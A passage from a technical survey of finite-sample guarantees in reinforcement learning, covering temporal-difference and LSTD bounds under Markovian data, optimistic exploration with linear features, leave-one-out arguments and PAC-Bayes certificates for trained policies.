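The theorem holds even for a chain with no stationary distribution. Lazaric and colleagues give the example of a chain on the real line that only moves to the right. It never revisits a state, but the error at the visited states still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the class contains the value function and the features are sufficiently independent.

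Lazaric and colleagues asked whether the factor $1/\nu$ in their regression bound is necessary. Self-normalised bounds, which measure the noise vector relative to $\hat G$, reduce this factor to a logarithm, given a lower bound on $\nu$.

The bound's constants are poor. With feature $f$ on the two-state chain and $V_{\max}=9.17$, the bound at 95% confidence is 15.6, larger than any of the values, although the standard error is 0.11. Azuma's inequality uses the range of the noise instead of its variance, which loosens the bound by a factor of about 6. Using $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ where the actual matrix gives $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)=9.17$ loosens it by another factor of 11.

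A guarantee under $\mu$ needs mixing both to show that $\hat G$ has no eigenvalue much smaller than those of $G$ and to compare $\|\cdot\|_n$ with the norm under $\mu$. For β-mixing paths, Lazaric and colleagues obtain a squared estimation error of order $1/n$, improving on the $1/\sqrt n$ of Antos and colleagues. They also improve the approximation term by replacing the inherent Bellman error with the distance between $V$ and the class. Tagorti and Scherrer (2014) extended the analysis to a multi-step version of LSTD and slightly improved the one-step bound.

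Each round of policy iteration needs data from the new policy, so the guarantee requires assumptions about the stationary distribution of every greedy policy the algorithm might reach. Lazaric and colleagues thought these assumptions were unavoidable for methods that evaluate a policy from its own data.

### Updating one observation at a time

LSTD stores a $d\times d$ matrix. The older algorithm TD(0) stores only the current parameter vector and updates it after each step:

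$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\big(r(X_t)+\gamma V_{\theta_t}(X_{t+1})-V_{\theta_t}(X_t)\big)\,\phi(X_t).$$

With independent transitions, $\theta_t$ is independent of the transition used to update it, and the average update points towards $\theta^*$. When the transitions come from a path, $X_t$ depends on the earlier states used to compute $\theta_t$, so the average update is biased.

The two-state chain with the indicator of A as its only feature shows the size of this effect. The algorithm changes $\theta$ only at visits to A, and the fixed point is $\theta^*=1/0.0595\approx16.8$. Whether the chain leaves A at a given visit is independent of the past, so the long-run average of $\theta_t$ over visits to A is exactly $\theta^*$. But a move to B changes $\theta$ by $\eta(1-\theta_t)$, about $-15.8\eta$ on average, and $\theta$ stays at this lower value until the chain returns to A. Since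 the chain spends half its time at B, the long-run average of all the iterates is $\theta^*-7.9\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, this average is 16.0 instead of 16.8.

Bhandari, Russo and Singal in 2018 and Srikant and Ying in 2019 bounded the bias by conditioning on the history up to time $t-k$, with $k$ about one mixing time. If $k$ is large enough, the state $X_t$ then has nearly its stationary distribution, so an update computed with $\theta_{t-k}$ would be almost unbiased. The parameter moves by an amount of order $k\eta$ in $k$ steps, which bounds the error from using $\theta_t$ instead. In the example, with $\eta=0.1$ and $k=22$, this argument bounds the bias by about 1.8, while the true bias is 0.79.

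The Poisson equation gives the bias exactly. Write $A(x)$ for the average given $X_t=x$ of the matrix $A_t=\phi(X_t)(\phi(X_t)-\gamma\phi(X_{t+1}))^\top$, and let $g$ solve

$$g(x)-\mathbb E[g(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]=A(x)-A.$$

Suppose that the chain and the iterates have settled into their joint long-run distribution, and let $b_t=r(X_t)\phi(X_t)$. Then $g(X_t)\theta_t$ and $g(X_{t+1})\theta_{t+1}$ have the same mean, so

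$$\mathbb E\big[(A(X_t)-A)\theta_t\big]=\mathbb E\big[g(X_{t+1})(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big]=\eta\,\mathbb E\big[g(X_{t+1})(b_t-A_t\theta_t)\big].$$

The bias is therefore proportional to $\eta$ and to the size of $g$, which grows with the mixing time. In the example, $A(x)-A=0.02975f(x)$ and $g=0.2975f$. The right-hand side is $0.235\eta$, and dividing by $A=0.02975$ recovers the $7.9\eta$.

### The exact leading term

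Mou, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation*, analysed TD(0) with a constant step size, returning the average of the second half of the iterates. Choose coordinates in which $G$ is the identity, and let $\Sigma=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\mathbb E[\delta_k\delta_0\,\phi(X_k)\phi(X_0)^\top]$ be the long-run covariance of the noise. When the reward is a known function of the state, their bound on the mean squared error under $\mu$ is a constant times

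$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\big)+\Big(\frac{t_{\rm mix}\,d}{(1-\kappa)^2n}\Big)^{4/3}\log^2n.$$

The second term omits factors for the noise level and the conditioning of the features. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $I-A$ is $\kappa\le\gamma$.

The first term, with constant 1, reproduces the standard errors in the table. Mixing affects this term through the sum over $k$. If the temporal differences at $\theta^*$ are martingale differences, only $k=0$ contributes, and the term is the same for a path as for independent transitions. With the constant feature, the sum is 19.

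Mou and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. A bias of order $\eta$ then adds order $n^{-4/3}$ to the squared error, the same power of $n$ as in the second term.

Earlier bounds for TD grew at least like $d^2/n$, because they used the largest possible size of a single random matrix $A_t$, which is typically of order $d$. Mou and colleagues improve this to $d/n$ by starting from a loose bound on the iterates and feeding it back into the recursion several times. Their result requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $t_{\rm mix}d/(1-\kappa)^2$, up to logarithms.

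The factor $t_{\rm mix}$ in this requirement is unavoidable, because a stay-or-redraw chain gives only about $n/t_{\rm mix}$ independent observations. The logarithms matter in practice. For the two-state chain with feature $f$, the condition without its unspecified constants holds only once $n$ reaches about ten million steps.

Their lower bound shows that, up to a constant, no estimator can avoid the first term on every problem. For any chain on a finite state space that mixes in finite time and can move to at least two states from every state, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top})/n$ on some nearby chain. This holds even if the answer is known in advance to lie in a ball whose radius is proportional to the square root of that quantity. The lower bound needs a sample of order $t_{\rm mix}^2d^2$, so optimality for each individual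 problem is unproved for sample sizes between $t_{\rm mix}d$ and $t_{\rm mix}^2d^2$.

The same paper covers TD(λ), which spreads each temporal difference over the features of earlier states, discounting them by $\alpha\gamma$ per step. (We write $\alpha$ for the algorithm's parameter because λ already denotes the eigenvalue.) In the worst case the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1-\alpha\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\inf_\theta\|V_\theta-V\|^2+\Big(t_{\rm mix}+\frac1{1-\alpha\gamma}\Big)\frac d{(1-\gamma)^3n}.$$

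A larger $\alpha$ reduces the approximation error and lengthens the memory of the noise. This bound suggests taking $\alpha$ to be the smaller of $\gamma$ and $1-1/t_{\rm mix}$. Mou and colleagues consider this choice too cautious, since the variance at small $\alpha$ is often much lower than in the worst case. They sketch a procedure that estimates both errors on a grid of values of $\alpha$, but do not prove that it works.

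### Kernel classes and the price of missing the value function

Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, extend LSTD to reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional classes in which a kernel function plays the part of the feature vectors. The richness of such a class depends on how fast the eigenvalues $\mu_j$ of the kernel decay. As in localisation, a fixed-point condition determines the rate. The critical radius $\delta$ is the smallest solution of

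$$\sqrt{\sum_j\min\{\mu_j/\delta^2,1\}}\le\frac{\sqrt n\,R}{\zeta}\,\delta,$$

where $R$ is a bound on the size of the target in the class, $\zeta$ is the noise level, and we omit a factor for the size of the eigenfunctions. The squared estimation error is then of order $R^2\delta^2$, up to logarithms.

For mixing, they assume that the minorisation condition holds on the whole state space, so from every state the next state is drawn from a common distribution with probability at least $1/\tau_*$. The proof cuts the path where the chain restarts and applies Adamczak's inequality to the cycles. For the two-state chain, $\tau_*=10$.

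For $d$ features, with $\sigma_m^2$ the variance of the martingale part of the temporal differences and $\Delta$ the Bellman residual, their bound is a constant times

$$\frac d{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_m^2}n+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{n/\tau_*}\Big)\log^2n.$$

Dependence in the data affects only the residual, whose effective sample size is $n/\tau_*$. Earlier bounds for TD, including that of Bhandari and colleagues, multiplied the whole error by the mixing time. If the eigenvalues decay like $j^{-2a}$, both terms instead shrink with exponent $2a/(2a+1)$. At $a=1$ this gives $n^{-2/3}$, the same rate that localisation gave for functions of bounded slope.

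Simulations with 5,000 repetitions per point agree with this. When the function class contained the value function, data from one path and data from independent transitions gave nearly the same error once the sample was large enough, for both a fast-mixing and a slow-mixing chain. When the class did not contain the value function, data from one path gave a larger error, and the gap was wider for the slow-mixing chain.

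Their lower bound contains the same two kinds of noise. Over a family of processes on $[0,1]$, no estimator can find the best approximation to $V$ in the class with a noise level below a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma(V)}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\tau_*}\,\|V-\Pi V\|,$$

where $\sigma^2(V)$ is the average variance of the next state's value and $\Pi V$ is the projection of $V$ onto the class. Small changes in the transition probabilities alter the value function, which gives the $\sigma(V)$ term. They also shift the stationary distribution, and with it the projection, which gives the other. In ordinary regression with independent data, standard excess-risk bounds do not depend on how far the class is from the truth. In policy evaluation, that distance makes even the best function in the class harder to find.

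The estimator that attains the lower bound, up to logarithms, looks several steps ahead. It uses the equation

$$V(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\gamma^lr(X_{t+l})+\gamma^KV(X_{t+K})\,\Big|\,X_t=x\Big],$$

which replaces the discount $\gamma$ by $\gamma^K$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=100$, the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma^K)$ is 1.6 instead of 100. The approximation error falls too. With the indicator of A as the only feature, the fitted value at A tends to 16.8 for $K=1$, 16.1 for $K=10$ and 11.2 for $K=100$, while the best possible fit is 9.17.

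Duan and Wainwright show that if the class contains $V$, the leading term of their bound is the same for every $K$, even though looking further ahead might seem to add noise. In their simulations of a slow chain with a poor class, at $\gamma=0.9$, the error fell substantially as $K$ rose from 1 to 5 to 10. A larger $K$ does not help when the only feature is constant, because every $K$ then gives the same estimate apart from end effects, the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the factor of 19 remains.

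On the classes that the lower bound covers, the guarantees can be improved only in their constants, their logarithms and the sample size from which they hold. The sample size leaves the most room for improvement. For $d$ features, Duan and Wainwright require $n$ to be at least a constant times $(\tau_*+K)\,d^2/(1-\gamma^K)^2$. With that constant set to 1, this is 440,000 steps for one-step LSTD and about 1,100 for $K=100$ on the two-state chain with $f$ and a constant function as features. They do not think the condition is tight, and leave improving it as an open problem.

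## Guarantees that cover every policy or value function an algorithm may produce

So far the data have come from one fixed policy. Many algorithms instead choose which action to try next, or estimate the transition probabilities and plan in the estimated model. Both kinds compute a value function $\hat V$ from observed transitions and then use the same transitions to estimate the average of $\hat V$ over next states. An inequality for a fixed function therefore does not apply, as in fitted Q-iteration.

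### Optimism in a linear model

Suppose an agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, $T=KH$ steps in total, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its *regret* is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best policy over the $K$ episodes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study *linear* decision processes, where

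$$P_h(\cdot\mid x,a)=\langle\phi(x,a),\nu_h(\cdot)\rangle$$

for a known feature vector $\phi(x,a)\in\mathbb R^d$ and $d$ unknown signed measures $\nu_h$. Expected rewards are also linear in $\phi$. For any function $V$ whatever, the expected value of $V$ at the next state is then linear in $\phi$, so linear regression always has the right form.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At step $h$ it regresses $r+\hat V_{h+1}(x')$ on $\phi$ over all past episodes, which gives a weight vector $w$. With $\Lambda=I+\sum_t\phi_t\phi_t^\top$, it sets

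$$\hat Q_h(x,a)=\min\Big\{\langle w,\phi(x,a)\rangle+b\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\;H\Big\},\qquad\hat V_h(x)=\max_a\hat Q_h(x,a).$$

The quantity $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ acts as the number of past observations in the direction $\phi$, so the *bonus* (the term with $b$) is large where data are scarce. If $b$ is large enough, $\hat Q_h$ is never below the true optimal value. The agent then takes the action with the largest $\hat Q_h$. If that action turns out to be worse than estimated, the agent has still collected data in a direction where it had little.

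Let $W_t$ be the difference between $\hat V_{h+1}$ at the $t$-th next state and its expected value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise in the regression at $\phi$ is at most $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ times $|\Lambda^{-1/2}\sum_t\phi_tW_t|$, so $b$ has to exceed this norm. For a fixed function with values in $[0,H]$, the self-normalised bound shows that the norm is at most of order $H\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

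Since $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the data, the proof covers every function it could be. The $d$ entries of $w$ and the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$ determine each such function. Changing the function by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere changes the length above by at most $2\epsilon\sqrt K$, so bounding the length on a fine grid over these entries is enough. The logarithm of the grid's size is of order $d^2$, and the union bound raises the required $b$ from order $H\sqrt d$ to order $Hd$. With 10 features, $H=20$, 100,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the bound on the length rises from about 100 to about 600, and nearly all of the increase comes from the 55 distinct entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$.

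The bonuses at each of the $H$ steps of an episode add up to at most order $b\sqrt{dK}$ over $K$ episodes. With $b$ of order $Hd$, this gives the theorem of Jin and colleagues, that the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$. A fixed-function bound would have given $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, so the cover adds a factor of $\sqrt d$. If the transition probabilities are only within $\zeta$ of a linear model in total variation, the bound has an extra term $\zeta dHT$, which is linear in the number of steps. The running time does not depend on the number of states. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and no further structure, $d=SA$, and the regret bound is $SA\sqrt H$ times the best bounds for that case.

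He, Zhao, Zhou and Gu removed the factor $\sqrt d$ in 2022. They split the estimated value function as $\hat V=V^*+(\hat V-V^*)$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value function. Since $V^*$ does not depend on the data, only the remainder $\hat V-V^*$ needs a cover. The variance of the remainder shrinks as the estimates improve, and in a Bernstein-type bound the $d^2$ multiplies only that variance. Their algorithm weights each observation by the inverse of an estimated variance, and it updates the value function rarely, which keeps the class of value functions small. The regret is of order $dH\sqrt T$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

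For kernel classes, *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers the optimistic value functions in the same way, measuring the distance between two functions by their largest difference. The argument is partly circular, because the cover must include every function with a bonus multiplier up to some limit, and the multiplier must exceed a noise bound that depends on the size of the cover. With $d$ features, a suitable multiplier always exists because it enters the size of the cover only through a logarithm. For kernel classes, this step needs an assumption about how fast the covering numbers grow. Covers of value functions remain a standard tool, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses one for problems where the agent maximises a concave function of how often it visits each state.

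### Optimism without a bonus

The matrix in the bonus contributes most to the size of the cover. GOLF, an algorithm that Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi published in 2021, has no bonus and works with general function classes. It keeps a set of candidate value functions that fit the data, picks the one with the highest value at the starting state, and runs its greedy policy.

Scale the rewards so that every regression target lies between 0 and 1. A candidate is a list $f_1,\dots,f_H$, with each $f_h$ in a class of $N$ functions, and we assume Bellman completeness. Let $L_h(f,g)$ be the sum over past episodes of $\big(f(s_h,a_h)-r_h-\max_{a'}g(s_{h+1},a')\big)^2$. A candidate stays in the set if, for every $h$,

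$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{f'}L_h(f',f_{h+1})+\ell,\qquad\ell=\log\frac{HN^2}\delta.$$

The subtracted minimum removes the variance of the targets, as it did for Antos and colleagues.

For a fixed pair $f,g$, let $e$ be the Bellman error $f-\mathcal Tg$ at an observed state and action, and let $W$ be the noise in the target. The loss of $f$ minus the loss of $\mathcal Tg$ on that observation is $e^2-2eW$. The targets lie between 0 and 1, so by the offset argument of Ziemann and Tu, $\exp\big(\sum(2eW-\frac12e^2)\big)$ has mean at most 1, whatever policies the agent has run. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\sum(2eW-\frac12e^2)\le\ell$ for all pairs, all steps of the episode and all episodes at once.

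On this event the optimal value function always stays in the set, so the value predicted by GOLF's chosen candidate is at least the optimal value. Every candidate in the set also satisfies $\sum e^2\le\ell+2\sum eW\le2\ell+\frac12\sum e^2$, so $\sum e^2\le4\ell$. With 1,000 functions per step, $H=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, each candidate's squared Bellman errors over all past episodes add up to at most about 79 at each step, even after a million episodes.

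Errors that are small on past data can still be large where the next policy goes. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi bound how often this can happen by the *Bellman eluder dimension* $d_E$, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each can reveal a Bellman error that the earlier ones did not. The regret is then of order $H\sqrt{d_EK\ell}$. For $d$ linear features, $d_E$ and the logarithm of the covering number are both of order $d$, which gives $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ in the units of the linear model. The factor of $\sqrt d$ disappears because the candidates are plain linear functions. However, nobody knows how to find the most optimistic candidate efficiently in general, whereas the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs only linear regressions.

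### Leaving out one state's data

Without features, covering all value functions on $S$ states means covering about $S$ free parameters. Suppose there are 1,000 states with 10 actions each, a simulator gives $N=10{,}000$ independent next states for each of the 10,000 state-action pairs, and $\gamma=0.99$, so that values lie between 0 and 100. An algorithm estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency and computes the optimal value function $\hat V$ of the estimated model.

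For a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in its average over next states by 2.5, for all pairs at once with 95% confidence. The supremum of this error over all functions with values in $[0,100]$ is 100 times the total variation distance between the estimated and true rows. That supremum is about 12.6 if the 1,000 next states are equally likely, so a better way of counting functions would not help. The proof has to use the fact that $\hat V$ depends only weakly on the data from any one state.

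Agarwal, Kakade and Yang did this in 2020 with an auxiliary model. Choose a state $s$, and let $V_u$ solve the Bellman equations of the estimated model at every other state, with the value at $s$ set to a number $u$. This makes $s$ an *absorbing* state, which the process never leaves and which is worth $u$. No sample drawn at $s$ enters $V_u$, so $V_u$ is independent of those samples and Hoeffding's inequality applies. If $u=\hat V(s)$, then $\hat V$ solves the same equations, and because their solution is unique, $V_u=\hat V$.

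We don't know $\hat V(s)$ in advance, but it is only one number. Changing $u$ by $\epsilon$ changes $V_u$ by at most $\epsilon$ at every state, because the Bellman equations shrink differences everywhere except at $s$. A grid of 5,000 values of $u$ includes one within 0.01 of $\hat V(s)$. A union bound over the grid raises the error bound from 2.5 to 3.3, and the bound then holds for $\hat V$ itself.

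Agarwal, Kakade and Yang used Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's to show that planning in the estimated model finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. This rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

### A robust average-reward problem

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, face the same dependence in a harder problem. A simulator draws $N$ next states for each state-action pair, but the real system may differ from the simulator. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward under the worst transition probabilities, chosen separately for each pair, within total variation distance $\sigma$ of the simulator's.

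Even for a fixed function $V$, the worst case introduces a supremum. Let $V^\circ=V-\min V$, and let the *span* of $V$ be its largest value minus its smallest. The worst-case average of $V$ over next states is

$$\min V+\max_{0\le\alpha\le\mathrm{span}(V)}\Big\{P\min(V^\circ,\alpha)-\sigma\alpha\Big\},$$

where $P$ averages over the simulator's next state. The formula clips $V$ at a level $\alpha$ because an adversary takes probability from the best next states first. The error from using estimated probabilities is then at most the largest error for any clipped function $\min(V^\circ,\alpha)$. This is a one-dimensional family, and a grid of $6N+1$ levels covers it up to an error of $\mathrm{span}(V)/(3N)$. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound give an error of at most

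$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)\,\iota}N}+\frac{\mathrm{span}(V)\,\iota}N,\qquad\iota=\log\frac{54\,SAN^2}{(1-\gamma)\delta},$$

for all pairs at once. At $N=10{,}000$, the 60,001 levels add 11 to the logarithm.

This bound covers the true optimal value function, which is fixed. The learned policy and its value function in the estimated model depend on all the data. Yang and colleagues state a bound of the same form for them, up to constants, with an extra term for the accuracy $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$ to which a solver has optimised the policy. This form comes from the auxiliary model. The worst-case Bellman equations also shrink differences between value functions, so fixing the value at one state makes the solution independent of that state's samples. The union bound then runs over two grids, one for the value at that state and one for the clipping level, and $\iota$ is large enough to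 cover both. The variance in the bound is that of the optimal value function of the estimated model, which the Bellman equations determine. The value function of a near-optimal policy could depend on the samples in any way, but it differs from the optimal one by at most $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$.

To get from discounted to average reward, Yang and colleagues choose a discount factor very close to 1. Values can then be enormous, but their spans stay small. Let $H_0$ and $H_\sigma$ measure how much the starting state matters under optimal play, in the simulator's model and in the worst case respectively. Each is the smallest span of a solution to the average-reward Bellman equation, or 1 if that is larger. Because the spans of the estimated value functions are random, the proof runs over a grid of possible spans, each twice the one before, and shows that the estimates cannot have a span much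 larger than the truth. Up to logarithms, the number of samples needed per pair is

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}\ \text{ if }\varepsilon\gtrsim\sigma H_0,\qquad\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2\Big)\ \text{ if }\varepsilon\lesssim\sigma H_0,$$

and a lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can need fewer in general.

For example, suppose $H_0=H_\sigma=10$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The discount factor is $1-\varepsilon/(3H_\sigma)\approx0.9997$, so values can reach 3,000, but the optimal values of any two states differ by at most 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 110,000 samples per pair are enough. Earlier bounds, which were quadratic in the span, required at least a million. A version of the algorithm that is not given the spans achieves the same rate.

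### When the learner collects its own episodes

The auxiliary model needs a simulator, or at least data whose collection didn't depend on the estimated values. If an agent chooses its actions using $\hat V$, the data from state $s$ influence which states it visits later, so leaving them out would change the rest of the sample. One alternative is to bound the relative entropy between the estimated and true next-state distributions. This bound covers every value function at once, and a Bernstein-type inequality converts it into an error bound that depends on the function's variance.

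Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build exploration bonuses from relative entropy for an agent that maximises $\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb E\,e^{\kappa G}$, where $G$ is the total reward of an episode of length $H$. For $\kappa>0$ this criterion puts extra weight on rare high returns. The best earlier upper bounds on the number of samples grew like $e^{2|\kappa|H}$, while the known lower bound grew like $e^{|\kappa|H}$.

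The gap is the one between Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. We need the mean of $e^{\kappa G}$ to a given relative accuracy, and $e^{\kappa G}$ lies between 1 and $e^{\kappa H}$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it requires a sample of order $(\text{range}/\text{mean})^2$, which can be $e^{2\kappa H}$. Bernstein's also uses the variance, which is at most the range times the mean, so it requires a sample of order at most $e^{\kappa H}$. At $\kappa H=10$ these are about 485 million and 22,000. Essakine and Vernade remove the extra exponential factor with sharper bonuses and a new stopping rule, and replace $H$ in the exponent by the largest total reward that any episode can produce.

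### Uniform bounds over policies

Instead of covering value functions, we can bound the error in the estimated value of every policy in a class. Suppose we have $m$ independent episodes from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$. The value of another policy $\pi$ is the average of the episode's return multiplied by the *importance weight*

$$\prod_{h=1}^H\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_b(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel from the ratio, so each policy defines one function of a whole episode. The ordinary theory for independent data applies to the class of these functions, with one random sign per episode, even though steps within an episode may be dependent.

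The weights can grow exponentially with the episode length $H$. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by a coin toss at each step, a deterministic policy has weight $2^H$ on a fraction $2^{-H}$ of the episodes and zero on the rest. With $H=20$, returns between 0 and 1, and a class of 1,000 policies, Bernstein's inequality can require about two billion episodes to estimate every policy's value to within 0.1.

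Yin, Bai and Wang (2021) avoid weights by evaluating every policy in a model estimated from the episodes. Their error bounds hold for whole classes of policies at once, so the best policy in the estimated model is $\varepsilon$-optimal after about $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, which is the optimal rate. Here $d_m$ is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy reaches any state and action at any step. In the earlier example with states $0,\dots,20$, an episode of random actions from state 0 reaches state 20 at the end of 20 steps with probability $2^{-20}$. So $d_m$ is below one in a million, and the number of episodes in the bound again grows exponentially with the number of steps.

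### Certificates for trained networks

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* combines Paulin's inequality with a PAC-Bayes bound over policies. Write $\mathrm{KL}$ for the relative entropy of a distribution $\rho$ over policies to the starting distribution, or *prior*. Let rewards lie in $[0,R]$, let $V^\pi$ be the expected discounted return of $\pi$ over $H$ steps, and let $\hat V^\pi$ be its weighted average over the $m$ episodes. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

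$$\mathbb E_\rho V^\pi\ge\mathbb E_\rho\hat V^\pi-R\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{m(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau_{\min}\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\log\frac{\sqrt2}\delta\Big)}.$$

By Paulin's inequality, the deviation $\Delta=V^\pi-\hat V^\pi$ of a fixed policy is sub-Gaussian with some variance factor $v$, so $\mathbb E\,e^{\Delta^2/(4v)}\le\sqrt2$. The average of $e^{\Delta^2/(4v)}$ over the prior also has mean at most $\sqrt2$, so by Markov's inequality it is at most $\sqrt2/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This event doesn't depend on $\rho$, so when it holds, the duality formula from the entropy method bounds the average of $\Delta^2/(4v)$ under every $\rho$ at once by $\mathrm{KL}+\log(\sqrt2/\delta)$.

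The paper builds the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network alongside networks that estimate its value. In experiments on four simulated robots, the certified return rises during training, and performance stays close to that of the unmodified algorithm. On one robot, the certificate becomes informative within 100,000 steps. The paper reports the certificates only as curves, but the settings indicate roughly how large they can be. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 episodes of 500 steps, the largest possible return is $99.3R$. The table gives the amount the bound subtracts, in units of $R$.

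| Relative entropy | $\tau_{\min}=4$ | $\tau_{\min}=100$ | $\tau_{\min}=1{,}000$ | Each episode as one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 36.5 | 16.2 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 51.4 | 163 (vacuous) | 72.1 |

The distributions are Gaussian with an initial standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, so moving the mean of a network with more than 65,000 weights by a total distance of only 0.1 produces a relative entropy of 50. The algorithm therefore periodically moves the prior towards the current policy and computes the bound on fresh episodes. Every 20,000 training steps it collects 50,000 steps for this purpose, but uses only part of them to compute the bound, so the true allowances are somewhat larger than those in the table.

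The bound in the last column uses no mixing time. It comes from applying the same PAC-Bayes argument with each episode's discounted return as a single independent observation. The theorem improves on this bound only when $\tau_{\min}$ is below $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=199$.

The proof also assumes that changing step $h$ of an episode changes its weighted return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}R$, which is true if all the importance weights are 1. Otherwise, changing one action changes the weight of the whole episode, and the weighted return can change by as much as $99.3R$ even if weighted rewards never exceed $R$. The bound in the last column remains valid, because it already allows the entire episode to change.

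The certificate also depends on $\tau_{\min}$, which the paper estimates from how fast the correlations between rewards decay, taking the largest of several estimates as a precaution. Its sensitivity test fixes $\tau_{\min}$ at values from 1 to 1,000, though Paulin's definition never gives a value below 4. On the two-state chain, using the mixing time of 7 instead of the $\tau_{\min}$ of 58.9 would make the allowance too small by a factor of 2.9.

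Banerjee and Alquier avoid such an estimate because their inequality needs only observed restarts, and the end of an episode is one. If no episode exceeds 500 steps, a cut-off of $u=500$ makes the unobservable term $b(u)$ exactly zero, so an analyst can compute the whole bound. The bound is loose, though. For the average reward per step of one policy, with rewards in $[0,1]$ and 100 full episodes, the 90% bound on the error is 0.80, compared with 0.12 from Hoeffding's inequality applied to the episode averages.
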